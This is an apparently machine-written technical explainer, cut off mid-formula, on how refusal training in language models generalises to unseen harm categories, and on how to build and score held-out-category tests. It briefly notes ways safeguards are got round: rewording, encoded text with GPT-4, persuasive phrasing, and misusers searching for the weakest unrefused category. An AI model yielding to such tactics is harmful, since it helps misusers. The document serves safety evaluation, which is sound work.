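# Robustness of language model refusals to kinds of misuse unseen in training

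## Refusal training, harm categories and unforeseen shifts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, including writing about scams and break-ins. Pretraining does not reliably teach a model to turn down requests, so developers teach this afterwards through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Cannot or Should Not?* (Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal as any output in which the model partly or completely declines to comply with an instruction.

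Developers draw the examples for refusal training from a written list of harms, such as fraud, malware or self-harm, but people may misuse models in ways the list doesn't cover. This section is about how a model responds to harmful requests of types that had few or no examples in its refusal training.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful prompts, writes or generates a refusal for each, and trains the model to produce it. Public collections of such pairs are large. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 prompts with responses, according to *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Some of its prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, so that a model does not learn to refuse every prompt that contains an alarming word. In the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3,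 an openly published model, more than 100,000 of the roughly 939,000 examples are refusals, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). The same paper notes that refusals have to be direct and unambiguous, which leaves little room to vary their wording. Any breadth in the data must therefore come mostly from the prompts.

Training of this kind is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over the training examples. If 20 of 10,000 refusal examples concern cheating in exams, a model that gets only those 20 wrong has an error rate of 0.2%. A harm with no examples adds nothing to the training error, however the model responds to it.

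Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older way of using these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After some supervised fine-tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

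Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. Each training step makes the refusal more probable and the compliant answer less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and the steps are larger where the model ranks the two answers wrongly. Under the RLHF objective, with its penalty, the reward for an answer depends on how much more probable the best possible model makes it than the frozen copy does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can train the model directly on the comparison.

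In reinforcement learning with a safety reward, the model generates its own answers and a grader scores them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for how well it follows the written safety policy and *h* for helpfulness, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly harmful answer has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward however useful it is. To use invented numbers, a curt refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, while a refusal that gives its reasons and offers a safe alternative might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, so training favours the fuller refusal. OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 on a simpler rule, which was to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the prompt. Other developers and academics have also moved towards explained refusals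 and safer alternatives, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites a growing line of work on them.

The list of harms enters this process at several points. Yuan and colleagues assume that every safety prompt has a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and that every category has a written specification of what counts as unsafe. In the supervised stage, they put the specification in front of the prompt, record the model's reasoning and answer, and then train the model to give that reasoning and answer without the specification. The grader in the reinforcement learning stage checks answers against the same specification, as does the final evaluation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, start from a "content policy", which defines the unsafe requests, and a "behavior policy", which sets out how the model should respond to each sort.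 They find their training prompts using a guard model, a separate classifier that marks text as safe or unsafe and so also depends on a definition of unsafe text.

A kind of misuse that nobody listed has no training prompts, specification or grading rubric. If the model refuses it, the refusal must come from pretraining or from what the model generalised from other harms.

A developer could instead write vaguer instructions, such as "choose the response that is less harmful". Mu and colleagues argued against this because it leaves the AI grader a great deal of discretion about what harm is, and a company that deploys a product wants tighter control over what the model refuses and in what style. Their argument seems right for the harms on the list, but the grader's discretion may be the only way to cover harms that the list omits.

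### Why any list is incomplete

A harm taxonomy sorts harms into classes, called harm categories. There is no agreed taxonomy for developers to adopt. One way to build one is to start from what companies and governments already prohibit. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives 314 specific categories, grouped under four broad headings, from the risks named in eight government policies and 16 company policies. Other taxonomies are much smaller. Those surveyed by von Recum and colleagues include ones with 14, 45, 61 and 66 categories.

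Companies also disagree about which categories of misuse to list. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of use of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI. Only four of its 15 general categories appear for all five companies: illegal activities, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Two companies specifically prohibit weapons development, and one specifically prohibits attacks on critical infrastructure. The licences of downloadable models show a similar pattern. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) tabulates five of these licences. All five restrict infringement or harm, lawbreaking and deceit, but DeepSeek's also restricts military use, for example, and Gemma's also restricts sexually explicit material.

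These comparisons are weaker evidence about training than they may seem. A ban on illegal activities already covers much of weapons development. A company may also train its model to refuse things that its terms don't mention, or forbid things in its terms without training the model to refuse them. The content policies and datasets behind developers' production models are mostly unpublished, as von Recum and colleagues complain, so outsiders usually cannot tell which harms a given model's refusal training covered. The terms do show that competent people writing the same sort of list produced different ones.

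No company policy in the 2024 comparison behind AIR 2024 mentioned the use of AI to disempower workers, for instance by undue surveillance, although the US president's October 2023 executive order on AI did. Every company's policy named harassment, but none covered more than six of the 11 specific behaviours that AIR 2024 lists under it.

Lists of harm categories also go out of date. OpenAI dropped its separate entries on military use and on depictions of violence when it revised its usage policies in 2024. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues changed the policy on wrongdoing to test whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A general overview of how car thieves work is now allowed. Mu and colleagues attribute such changes to more capable models and changes in how people use them, either of which can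 make old safety data obsolete.

A developer's own products can change how people use its models. Davidson and colleagues observe that under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. A list of medical misuses written before the launch would need review.

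New capabilities are harder to plan for because a developer may not know that its model has them. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out that models pick up abilities from pretraining unpredictably, and that safety fine-tuning can only act on an undesirable capability that somebody knows about. They give the example of GPT-4's ability to read encoded text. Users exploited it to get around the model's safeguards, and more careful drafting of the harm categories would not have prevented this.

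### New wording, rare categories and unseen categories

Harmful requests made after a model's release can differ from its training data in three ways, and we can infer little about one of these from results on another.

- **A known harm in new wording.** The training data contain many requests for emails in which the sender pretends to be a bank. A user asks for a chatty text message, in Welsh, from a building society.
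- **A rare category.** The data contain thousands of prompts about fraud and 20 about cheating in exams. A user asks the model to sit an online exam in their place.
- **An unseen category.** The data contain nothing about the surveillance of workers. A manager asks for help in guessing, from staff messages, who is thinking of joining a union.

Rewording a request can be enough to get past a refusal. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a question about fireworks that asked for the same information, and the model answered one and refused the other. A large literature covers this problem, much of it about deliberate attacks. The discussion from here on is about rare and unseen categories, where the harm itself is unfamiliar and the user may be asking in plain words.

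"Unseen" here means absent from refusal training. Pretraining text may still discuss the surveillance of workers at length, including people's objections to it, and a model might draw on that. Whether a category counts as unseen also depends on how finely the categories are divided. If the refusal training data cover bullying but not doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them), doxxing is unseen even though the broader category of harassment is seen.

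A shift between training and use is specified if the developer described it in advance, and unspecified otherwise. Rare categories often give rise to specified shifts. Exam cheating, for example, is on the list, so the developer can note that it may be far more common among users than among the training examples, and can train for that difference with a method such as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). An unseen category is usually an unspecified shift, because a developer who could describe the harm in advance could usually have listed it. However, a developer may know about a harm and have no examples of it yet. A researcher may also remove a familiar category from the training data on purpose. Training then uses no information about the shift, but the researcher knows what it is, having chosen the category from harms that people could already name.

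### Refusal rates

The average refusal rate is the share of all harmful test prompts that a model refuses, and the worst-category refusal rate is the lowest rate among the categories tested. If a test has 100 harmful prompts in each of four categories and a model refuses 99, 98, 97 and 60 of them, its average refusal rate is 354 out of 400, or 88.5%, and its worst-category rate is 60%. The model lets through about one in nine harmful prompts overall but two in five in the fourth category, so someone who saw only the average might badly underestimate how often it fails there.

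A model that doesn't refuse a dubious question may still answer with general information that helps nobody do damage, as models trained like GPT-5 do by design. The harmful response rate counts only the harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. If 25 of the 40 unrefused prompts in the fourth category got harmless answers and the other 15 got harmful ones, the category's harmful response rate is 15%, although its refusal rate is 60%. If all six unrefused prompts in the other categories also got harmful answers, the rate for the whole test is 21 out of 400, or a little over 5%.

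A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these measures but be useless, so an evaluation also needs to count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. Over-refusal is a common side effect of safety training. Mu and colleagues found that their baseline, trained on human preference data, was about as safe as the model they trained with detailed rules but refused many more safe prompts. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, the baseline reached 91.7 and the rule-trained model 97.1. A high refusal rate on an unfamiliar harm could also reflect a general increase in refusals, and only harmless prompts on the same topic can test for this.

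The worst-category rate covers only the categories in the test. In the example, 60% is the lowest of four rates, and the rate for a fifth category that nobody thought of could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the general point that training data fix a model's behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on that slice but differ elsewhere. Two models could behave the same on all 400 prompts and differently on the manager's request about the union.

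Refusals may still fail to extend to kinds of misuse unseen in training. Anwar and colleagues note that fine-tuning done mostly in English tends to carry over to many other languages, but it fails for some of the less common ones in ways that people did not predict. They also warn that developers train hard against bad behaviour in simple, well-known settings, so good scores in those settings are weak evidence about any others.

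A developer has refusal rates for the harms it thought of, but users will also ask the model for help with others. The practical question is what the developer can infer about misuse that nobody listed, from those rates or from any other test it could run before release.

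## How to build a test with an unseen category

A developer can delete every example of one known harm from the refusal training data, train a model on the rest, and see whether the model refuses that harm anyway. The deleted harm stands in for one that nobody has thought of, which can't be tested directly. Researchers call this leave-one-category-out evaluation. *LOKI* (2025) used a simple version in fraud detection. It trained a classifier on four of five categories of scam-related search query, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each category had been left out once.

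For refusals, the procedure is:

1. Choose a taxonomy, and the categories in it to hold out.
2. Label every training prompt with all the categories it touches.
3. Remove the held-out category from the training data, along with every prompt that overlaps with it.
4. Choose a starting model that does not already refuse harmful requests.
5. Train it on the remaining data, and train a second copy on all the data for comparison.
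6. Test both on harmful prompts from the held-out category and on harmless prompts about the same subject.
7. Repeat for the next category.

Most mistakes in this procedure make a model look better at refusing unfamiliar harms than it is, although a few have the opposite effect.

### Choosing the taxonomy

Two public benchmarks have taxonomies detailed enough for this. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 5,694 test prompts for the AIR 2024 taxonomy, whose 314 risks come from regulations and company policies. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 44 categories with ten prompts in each. Xie and colleagues built the categories by merging the taxonomies of ten test sets from earlier research and splitting up vague categories such as "illegal activities". They then used GPT-4 to sort the old prompts into the new categories. Four of them read the prompts GPT-4 had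 put under "Others" and revised the taxonomy, repeating this until all four agreed it needed no more changes.

A list made this way depends on what earlier researchers chose to test, and they missed a lot. Zeng and colleagues found that, of the 45 mid-level categories in AIR 2024, HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None of these three benchmarks covered automated decisions about people (such as who gets a loan), non-consensual nudity or unfair market practices. AIR 2024 is the better source for a developer who wants to hold out harms that researchers tend to overlook.

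AIR 2024 also has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, so a tester can choose how much to hold out. Holding out all hate speech is a harder test than holding out only hate speech about occupation, so a result means little if the level isn't reported. The finest level is still useful for labelling and reporting, because refusals vary a lot within the broader categories. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many models often complied when it was about occupation or genetic information.

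Each held-out category needs its own training run, so covering them all would take 45 runs at the third level and 314 at the fourth. Most testers will only be able to test a sample. They should choose it before seeing any results, or they may end up with the categories that generalise best. The sample should include only harms that the fully trained model refuses. Most of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested gave legal advice when asked, and if the developer accepts that, a model trained without that category hasn't failed the test by giving legal advice.

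It is also better to start with plainly worded prompts, because when a model fails on a reworded prompt from a held-out category, the tester can't tell whether the new harm or the new wording caused the failure. In Xie and colleagues' tests, persuasive wording nearly always made models comply more, in some cases by over 60 percentage points. SORRY-Bench keeps its 440 basic prompts, all plain instructions, separate from 8,800 reworded versions. About two thirds of the AIR-Bench prompts are rewordings that use uncommon dialects or appeal to authority.

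### Labelling the data and removing a category

AIR-Bench and SORRY-Bench are test sets, so the developer still has to label its own training prompts. A language model can do most of this, as GPT-4 did for SORRY-Bench, but each prompt must be allowed several labels. For example, a request for a fake bank email that installs spyware is both fraud and malware. Suppose a dataset has 500 prompts labelled as malware and another 200 that also involve malware but are labelled only as fraud. A developer who deletes only the 500 leaves the model with 200 examples of refusing malware. Malware is then a rare category rather than an unseen one, and the measured refusal rate will probably be too high.

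The labeller also needs an "other" option, and someone should check how the labeller uses it. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several safety taxonomies and tested whether models could tell when an unsafe prompt no longer fitted any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force such prompts into the remaining categories. A labeller that does this will put examples of the held-out harm in neighbouring categories, so a person should read a sample from each of those.

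A differently worded test taxonomy can still contain categories seen in training. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses independently designed taxonomies for training and evaluation, with different names and groupings, so that a good score could not come from memorised labels. But ten of the 12 broad evaluation classes have a loose counterpart in training. For example, "WMDs" in one list corresponds to "Indiscriminate Weapons" in the other.

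The developer has to remove the test category from every part of refusal training: the imitation examples, the preference pairs, the reinforcement learning prompts, and any written safety specification the model learns from. A specification that still forbids malware may teach the model to refuse it even after every malware prompt has been removed. The developer should also search the training data for copies of the test prompts, since public datasets reuse prompts from one another. For example, 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts are identical to prompts in the older datasets it drew on.

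It is harder to decide which harmless prompts to remove from the training data. Some refusal datasets include harmless requests that look like malware requests. These should be removed, because a developer who had never thought of malware would not have written them. Ordinary programming questions should stay, because that developer would still have them in their general training data. Without them, the model might refuse any unfamiliar request about software, and its refusals of malware requests would look like evidence that it recognises malware.

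Deleting a large category also leaves less refusal training overall, which could lower refusals for every harm. A third copy of the model, trained after deleting the same number of prompts at random, would show how much of the drop comes from having less training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a simpler comparison for a guard model. Its researchers removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data and compared the result with a copy trained on all the data. Performance was comparable on three of the four topics, which they took as evidence of robust generalisation. This is encouraging, but the guard model would protect less well against an unseen harm that resembles the fourth topic. The result also may not apply to chat models, which have to decide whether to answer a prompt rather than only classify it.

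### The starting model

If a model already refuses malware requests, deleting malware from the training data will show very little. Released chat models have all had refusal training, and outsiders rarely know which harms it covered. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the released versions of three models refused nearly everything in the benchmarks, which left almost no room to measure an improvement. A proper test has to start from either a base model, which has had only pretraining, or an "abliterated" model, which is a released model with its refusals removed.

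Base models and abliterated models both have drawbacks as starting points. A base model needs some fine-tuning before it follows instructions, and general instruction data often contain refusals. The Tulu 3 data contain enough of them to invalidate the experiment unless the developer filters them out. An abliterated model already follows instructions, but removing its refusals may not remove everything it learned about which requests are harmful. A little new training to refuse fraud requests might then bring back its old refusals of malware requests. The base model seems the safer choice for anyone who can do the extra work. In either case, the developer should first run the held-out prompts through the starting model. If it already refuses 30% of them, only the part of the final score above 30% can be due to the new training.

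Pretraining data usually includes a lot of text about any category that researchers can hold out, such as malware. The test therefore measures whether training on other harms leads the model to apply what it learned in pretraining to the held-out one. A form of misuse that arises after pretraining may have no such coverage, so scores on held-out categories probably overestimate how well the model would refuse requests for it. Holding out a few obscure or recent harms alongside the well-known ones would give some idea of how large the overestimate is.

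### A new harm or a new source

Prompts from the same dataset tend to be similar in length, tone and format as well as subject. A model can therefore do badly on a new dataset even if it covers harms the model was trained on, or do well on a new harm because the prompts look like its training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests for the first problem by holding out every prompt from one dataset.

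*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the source matters for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, ranging from plain harmful requests to instructions hidden in emails. The main classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Fomin scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

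Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. The gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points for the four models tested, and it varied greatly by dataset. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

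Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But such shortcuts can't fully explain the gap, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, and deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the score. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets, also failed to close it.

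Fomin also compared holding out one dataset with holding out a whole category. The category of plain harmful requests consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. When one was held out and the other stayed in training, accuracy on this category was 71.1%. When both were held out, it was 44.6%, so the classifier missed more than half of the harmful requests. For jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and hidden instructions, holding out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by a point or less. Holding out one dataset can therefore be a much weaker test than holding out a category if a similar dataset stays in training.

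These results show that the choice of protocol can matter a great deal, but they don't measure how well refusals generalise. Fomin's classifiers label prompts, and the underlying language models never had to answer or refuse them. The categories are also types of attack. All plain harmful requests count as one category, whether they concern fraud, malware or anything else, so nobody held out one particular kind of harm.

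For refusals, it is best to vary the harm and the source separately. This takes a training dataset with many categories, one of which the developer removes and keeps for testing, and a second dataset, from a different source, that covers the same harms. With invented refusal rates, the results might look like this:

| | Prompts from the training source | Prompts from a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the training data | 98% | 84% |
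| Held-out harm | 91% | 80% |

Of the 18-point drop from 98% to 80%, 14 points are due to the new source, because they disappear there even when the harm is familiar. Holding out the harm lowers the result by seven points on the old source and four on the new one. Comparing only the 98% with the 80% would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the unfamiliar harm.

### Checking whether two sets of prompts differ

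A two-sample test can show whether a set of test prompts differs from the training prompts at all. The tester converts each prompt into a list of numbers with a text encoder, trains a simple classifier to predict which set a prompt came from, and scores it on prompts held out from its training. An AUC of about 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the sets apart, and an AUC near 1 means it nearly always can. Kumar and colleagues got about 0.5 for two halves of their training data, and 0.96 or more for the training data against each of three public benchmarks.

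A high AUC doesn't prove that the harms are new, because the classifier may be separating the sets by length or grammar. Xie and colleagues point out that every prompt in AdvBench is an imperative, so a training set full of questions would be easy to tell apart from it even if both sets covered the same harms. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the harms are the same either, because the encoder may not capture a difference that affects the model's behavior, or the sample may be too small.

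The test is more informative within one category. If a classifier separates the training set's fraud prompts from the test set's with an AUC near 1, the two sets differ in something besides the broad category. That difference probably affects the held-out category too, so some of the drop in refusals there may be unrelated to the new harm.

### Matched harmless prompts

Testers give a model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to check that it has not just become more likely to refuse everything. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, and measures the share that the model wrongly rejects. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses three collections of harmful prompts and three of harmless ones. Two of the harmless collections imitate the style of attacks, and the third contains everyday prompts as a sanity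 check.

General sets like these can miss over-refusal on the subject being tested. For malware, the tester needs harmless prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones, such as questions about how antivirus software works or requests for a script that deletes old files. Suppose a model refuses 85% of the harmful malware prompts. If it refuses 5% of the matched harmless ones, it is telling the two apart fairly well. If it refuses 70%, it has mostly learned to avoid the subject and will refuse many honest questions about security. XSTest might show the same low over-refusal rate in both cases.

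### Judging the answers

These tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a program or another language model judge them. Judges differ in what they count as a refusal. For example, they may classify an answer differently if a model responds to a request for malware with two paragraphs on what malware is and why it is illegal, but never explicitly declines.

- A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" will find no refusal.
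- SORRY-Bench will count a refusal, because its rule is that any answer without substantial content that directly assists the request is one.
- AIR-Bench scores answers 0, 0.5 or 1 and counts only the 1s as refusals. This one would probably get 0.5, the score for answers that neither refuse nor engage directly.
- A guard model will probably rate the answer safe.

Such answers are common enough to change results. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a phrase search and the guard model Llama Guard gave conflicting results on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of these cases, Llama Guard rated the answer safe and the phrase search found no refusal. A model trained to give safe alternatives, as GPT-5 was, will look worse on a phrase search than one that refuses curtly, even if neither model ever helps anyone do harm. Testers should report the refusal rate and the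 harmful response rate separately.

Xie and colleagues compared many judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A phrase search scored 0.37 and GPT-4o scored 0.79. A small model fine-tuned on 2,640 of the human labels reached 0.81 at a fraction of the cost. Three guard models scored between 0.36 and 0.61, but part of their disagreement with the labels must arise because they detect harmful content rather than refusals.

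Guard models can also give too much weight to the wording of a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that one guard training set contained no harmful answers that included a refusal, and that such answers made up 0.26% of another. A guard model trained on such data has few or no examples of answers that open with an apology and then help, so it may classify them as safe.

A judge can mistake a broken answer for either an unsafe answer or a refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these answers unsafe, but they would count as refusals under SORRY-Bench's rule. Refusal training that damages a model's ability to write could therefore look like a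 failure with one judge and a success with the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. A tester can also read some of the answers.

The judge may have the same gap as the model. If its instructions also leave out the held-out harm, it may pass harmful answers in the same category where the model gives them. Zeng and colleagues wrote separate judging instructions for each category and reached a kappa of 0.86. A tester can do the same for the held-out category, as long as the instructions stay out of the model's training. People should also label a sample of answers from that category, because good agreement overall can hide poor agreement on one harm. If a model gives harmful answers to 40% of malware prompts and the judge misses half of those answers, the reported rate will be 20%, and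 malware may look no worse than the categories the model trained on.

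## How to read average and worst-category scores

A test gives a refusal rate for each harm category, and most reports reduce these to an average, a lowest score or both. The average can be high even if the model nearly always complies with harmful requests in one category. The lowest of many scores tends to understate that category's true refusal rate, usually because the test happened to include prompts in that category that the model was less likely to refuse.

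### What an average can hide

Suppose a test has *K* categories with equal numbers of prompts, and the model refuses a share *A* of all the prompts. Its failures then add up to *K*(1 − *A*) categories' worth of prompts. If they all fall in one category, the refusal rate there is

1 − *K*(1 − *A*),

or zero if this comes out negative. With 45 categories and an average of 98%, the failures amount to 0.9 of a category. The model might refuse 98% of requests in every category, or it might refuse everything in 44 of them and only 10% in the other, and the average would be the same.

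As the number of categories grows, more of them can fail completely without changing a high average. Over the 314 risks at the finest level of the AIR 2024 taxonomy, a model can average 98% even if it never refuses requests in six of them. A small category also has little effect on the refusal rate over all requests. HarmBench, a public set of about 400 harmful requests, has only 22 in its category of general harm, so a model could comply with all 22 and still refuse more than 94% of the whole set.

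Averages also depend on the mix of prompts, and users don't send requests in the same proportions as a test. The model in the earlier example refuses 99%, 98%, 97% and 60% of the prompts in four equal categories, for an average of 88.5%. If 70% of the harmful requests it gets after release fall in the fourth category, and the rest divide evenly among the others, its average refusal rate will fall to about 71%. The worst-category rate stays at 60% whatever the mix. The main argument for reporting it is that no mix of these four categories could produce a lower average.

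### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Now suppose a model has no weak category at all. It refuses 95% of requests in each of 45 categories, and the test has ten prompts per category. If the prompts are independent, the number of failures in a category follows a binomial distribution:

- The chance of no failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599.
- The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.315.
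- The chance of two or more, which means a score of 80% or less, is the remaining 0.086.

Each category has a 0.086 chance of scoring 80% or less, so the chance that all 45 score higher is (1 − 0.086)⁴⁵, or about 0.017. The lowest score will therefore be 80% or less about 98% of the time, and 70% or less about 41% of the time. A tester who looked only at the lowest score would nearly always report a weak category where there isn't one. SORRY-Bench's basic set has almost exactly this design, with 44 categories of ten prompts.

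The obvious remedy is more prompts, but it takes a lot of them. With the same 45 categories and the same true rate of 95%, the median lowest score rises like this:

| Prompts per category | Prompts in total | Median lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 450 | 80% |
| 50 | 2,250 | 88% |
| 100 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 45,000 | 93.5% |

Rewording old prompts is an easy way to lengthen a test, but it adds less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of each of ten prompts, and the results for versions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the 200 prompts by 1 + 19 × 0.3, so they give about as much information as 30 independent prompts.

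A tester who can't run more prompts can still report confidence intervals. If a model refuses eight out of ten prompts in a category chosen in advance, the exact 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from 44% to 97%. To have 95% confidence in all 45 intervals at once, the tester needs to compute each at a level of about 99.9%, and the interval for eight out of ten then runs from 26% to over 99%. Ten prompts per category are enough to detect a very low refusal rate but very little else. Perfect scores need intervals too, since a model that refuses only 74% of requests will still refuse ten out of ten in about one in every 20 tests.

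Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each category's score towards the average, and moves it further the fewer prompts the category has. A simple version adds *m* imaginary prompts to each category, refused at the average rate. With an average of 95% and *m* = 20, a score of 8 out of 10 becomes (8 + 19) / 30, or 90%, while a score of 80 out of 100 becomes (80 + 19) / 120, or 82.5%. The second score stays lower because it is based on ten times as many real prompts.

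The choice of *m* should depend on how much more the scores vary than they would by chance. If the true rate were 95% in every category, scores on ten prompts each would have a standard deviation of about seven points. If the observed standard deviation is also seven points, the test gives no evidence that the categories differ, and *m* should be very large. If it is ten points, the usual formula gives an *m* of about seven, and a score of 8 out of 10 is adjusted to 86%.

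Shrinkage gives better estimates for most categories, but it can give too high a score to a category that really is unusually weak, which is the kind a safety test is meant to find. It seems best to use shrinkage to decide which categories to retest. The tester can then write new prompts for the lowest few and score them using only those prompts. The tester didn't use the new prompts to choose the categories, so the new scores don't have the same downward bias.

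### What the tested categories imply about a new one

Under a strong assumption, a developer can use scores on tested categories to limit the estimated chance that a model will do worse on an unlisted harm than on any of them. Suppose a tester scores one fixed model on *K* categories, and the model has had no refusal training on any of them. The strong assumption is that the next new category is exchangeable with those *K*, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance. Each of the *K* + 1 categories is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one scores below all the others is at most 1/(*K* + 1), and somewhat less if ties are common.

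If a new category is exchangeable with the 45 tested ones, the chance that it scores below all of them is at most 1/46, or 2.2%. A developer who wants a limit of 5% needs 19 tested categories. The limit is higher for several new categories together. With ten, all exchangeable with the 45, the chance that at least one scores below every tested category is at most 10/55, or 18%.

The rule doesn't limit how far below the others a new category might fall. If the lowest of 45 scores is 70%, the next category could still score zero. The rule also compares scores measured on equal numbers of prompts. With ten prompts per category, chance may have pushed the lowest tested score well below the true rate of any tested category, which would make it easy for a new category to score higher.

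Two common kinds of result don't meet the conditions. Scores on categories included in refusal training don't, because training on a harm should raise its score, and a new harm won't have been trained on. Leave-one-category-out scores come from untrained categories, but each one measures a different model. To apply the rule as stated, a developer would have to hold out all *K* categories when training a single model. That model would get much less refusal training and would probably be worse than the one the developer plans to release.

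Even with a suitable model, it is doubtful that the held-out harms are exchangeable with new ones, because pretraining text probably covers the held-out harms better. A lopsided taxonomy causes a similar problem. If 30 of the 45 categories are varieties of hate speech, the test provides a lot of evidence about refusals of a new variety of hate speech but very little about refusals to help with a new way to rig an auction.

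Misusers break the assumption in a different way, by choosing which kind of misuse to use. Suppose 100 kinds of misuse are missing from the list, and each is exchangeable with the 45 tested categories. If someone tries them all and keeps the one that the model refuses least, the chance that its refusal rate is below that of every tested category can be as high as 100/145, or 69%, compared with the limit of 2.2% for a single category drawn blindly.

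Few people would search like that, because most want something in particular. A fraudster gains nothing from a model that helps with poaching. But there is usually more than one way to commit fraud, and people tell each other which requests work. Over time, misuse will probably shift towards requests the model fails to refuse, so a developer should treat 1/(*K* + 1) as the optimistic case.

### Whether refusal is a single trait

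It would be easier to predict how well a model refuses a new category of harm if the tendency to refuse harmful requests were a single trait. The model's scores on known harms would then show how much of the trait it had, and a new harm would differ from them only in how hard it was to refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal is a single trait, using methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits.

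The data came from HELM Safety, a leaderboard hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. Three of these, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, and nearly every model passed nearly every item. These datasets are saturated, meaning they can no longer separate the models. The models passed only 67% of the fourth, HarmBench, so the analysis used that dataset. It covered 81 models and 398 prompts, and an answer passed only if two language model judges both gave it a perfect safety score.

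A pass rate alone can't settle whether refusal is one trait, because two groups of prompts may get different scores just by differing in difficulty. Item response theory, which is widely used to analyse exams, separates the two explanations. In its basic form, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

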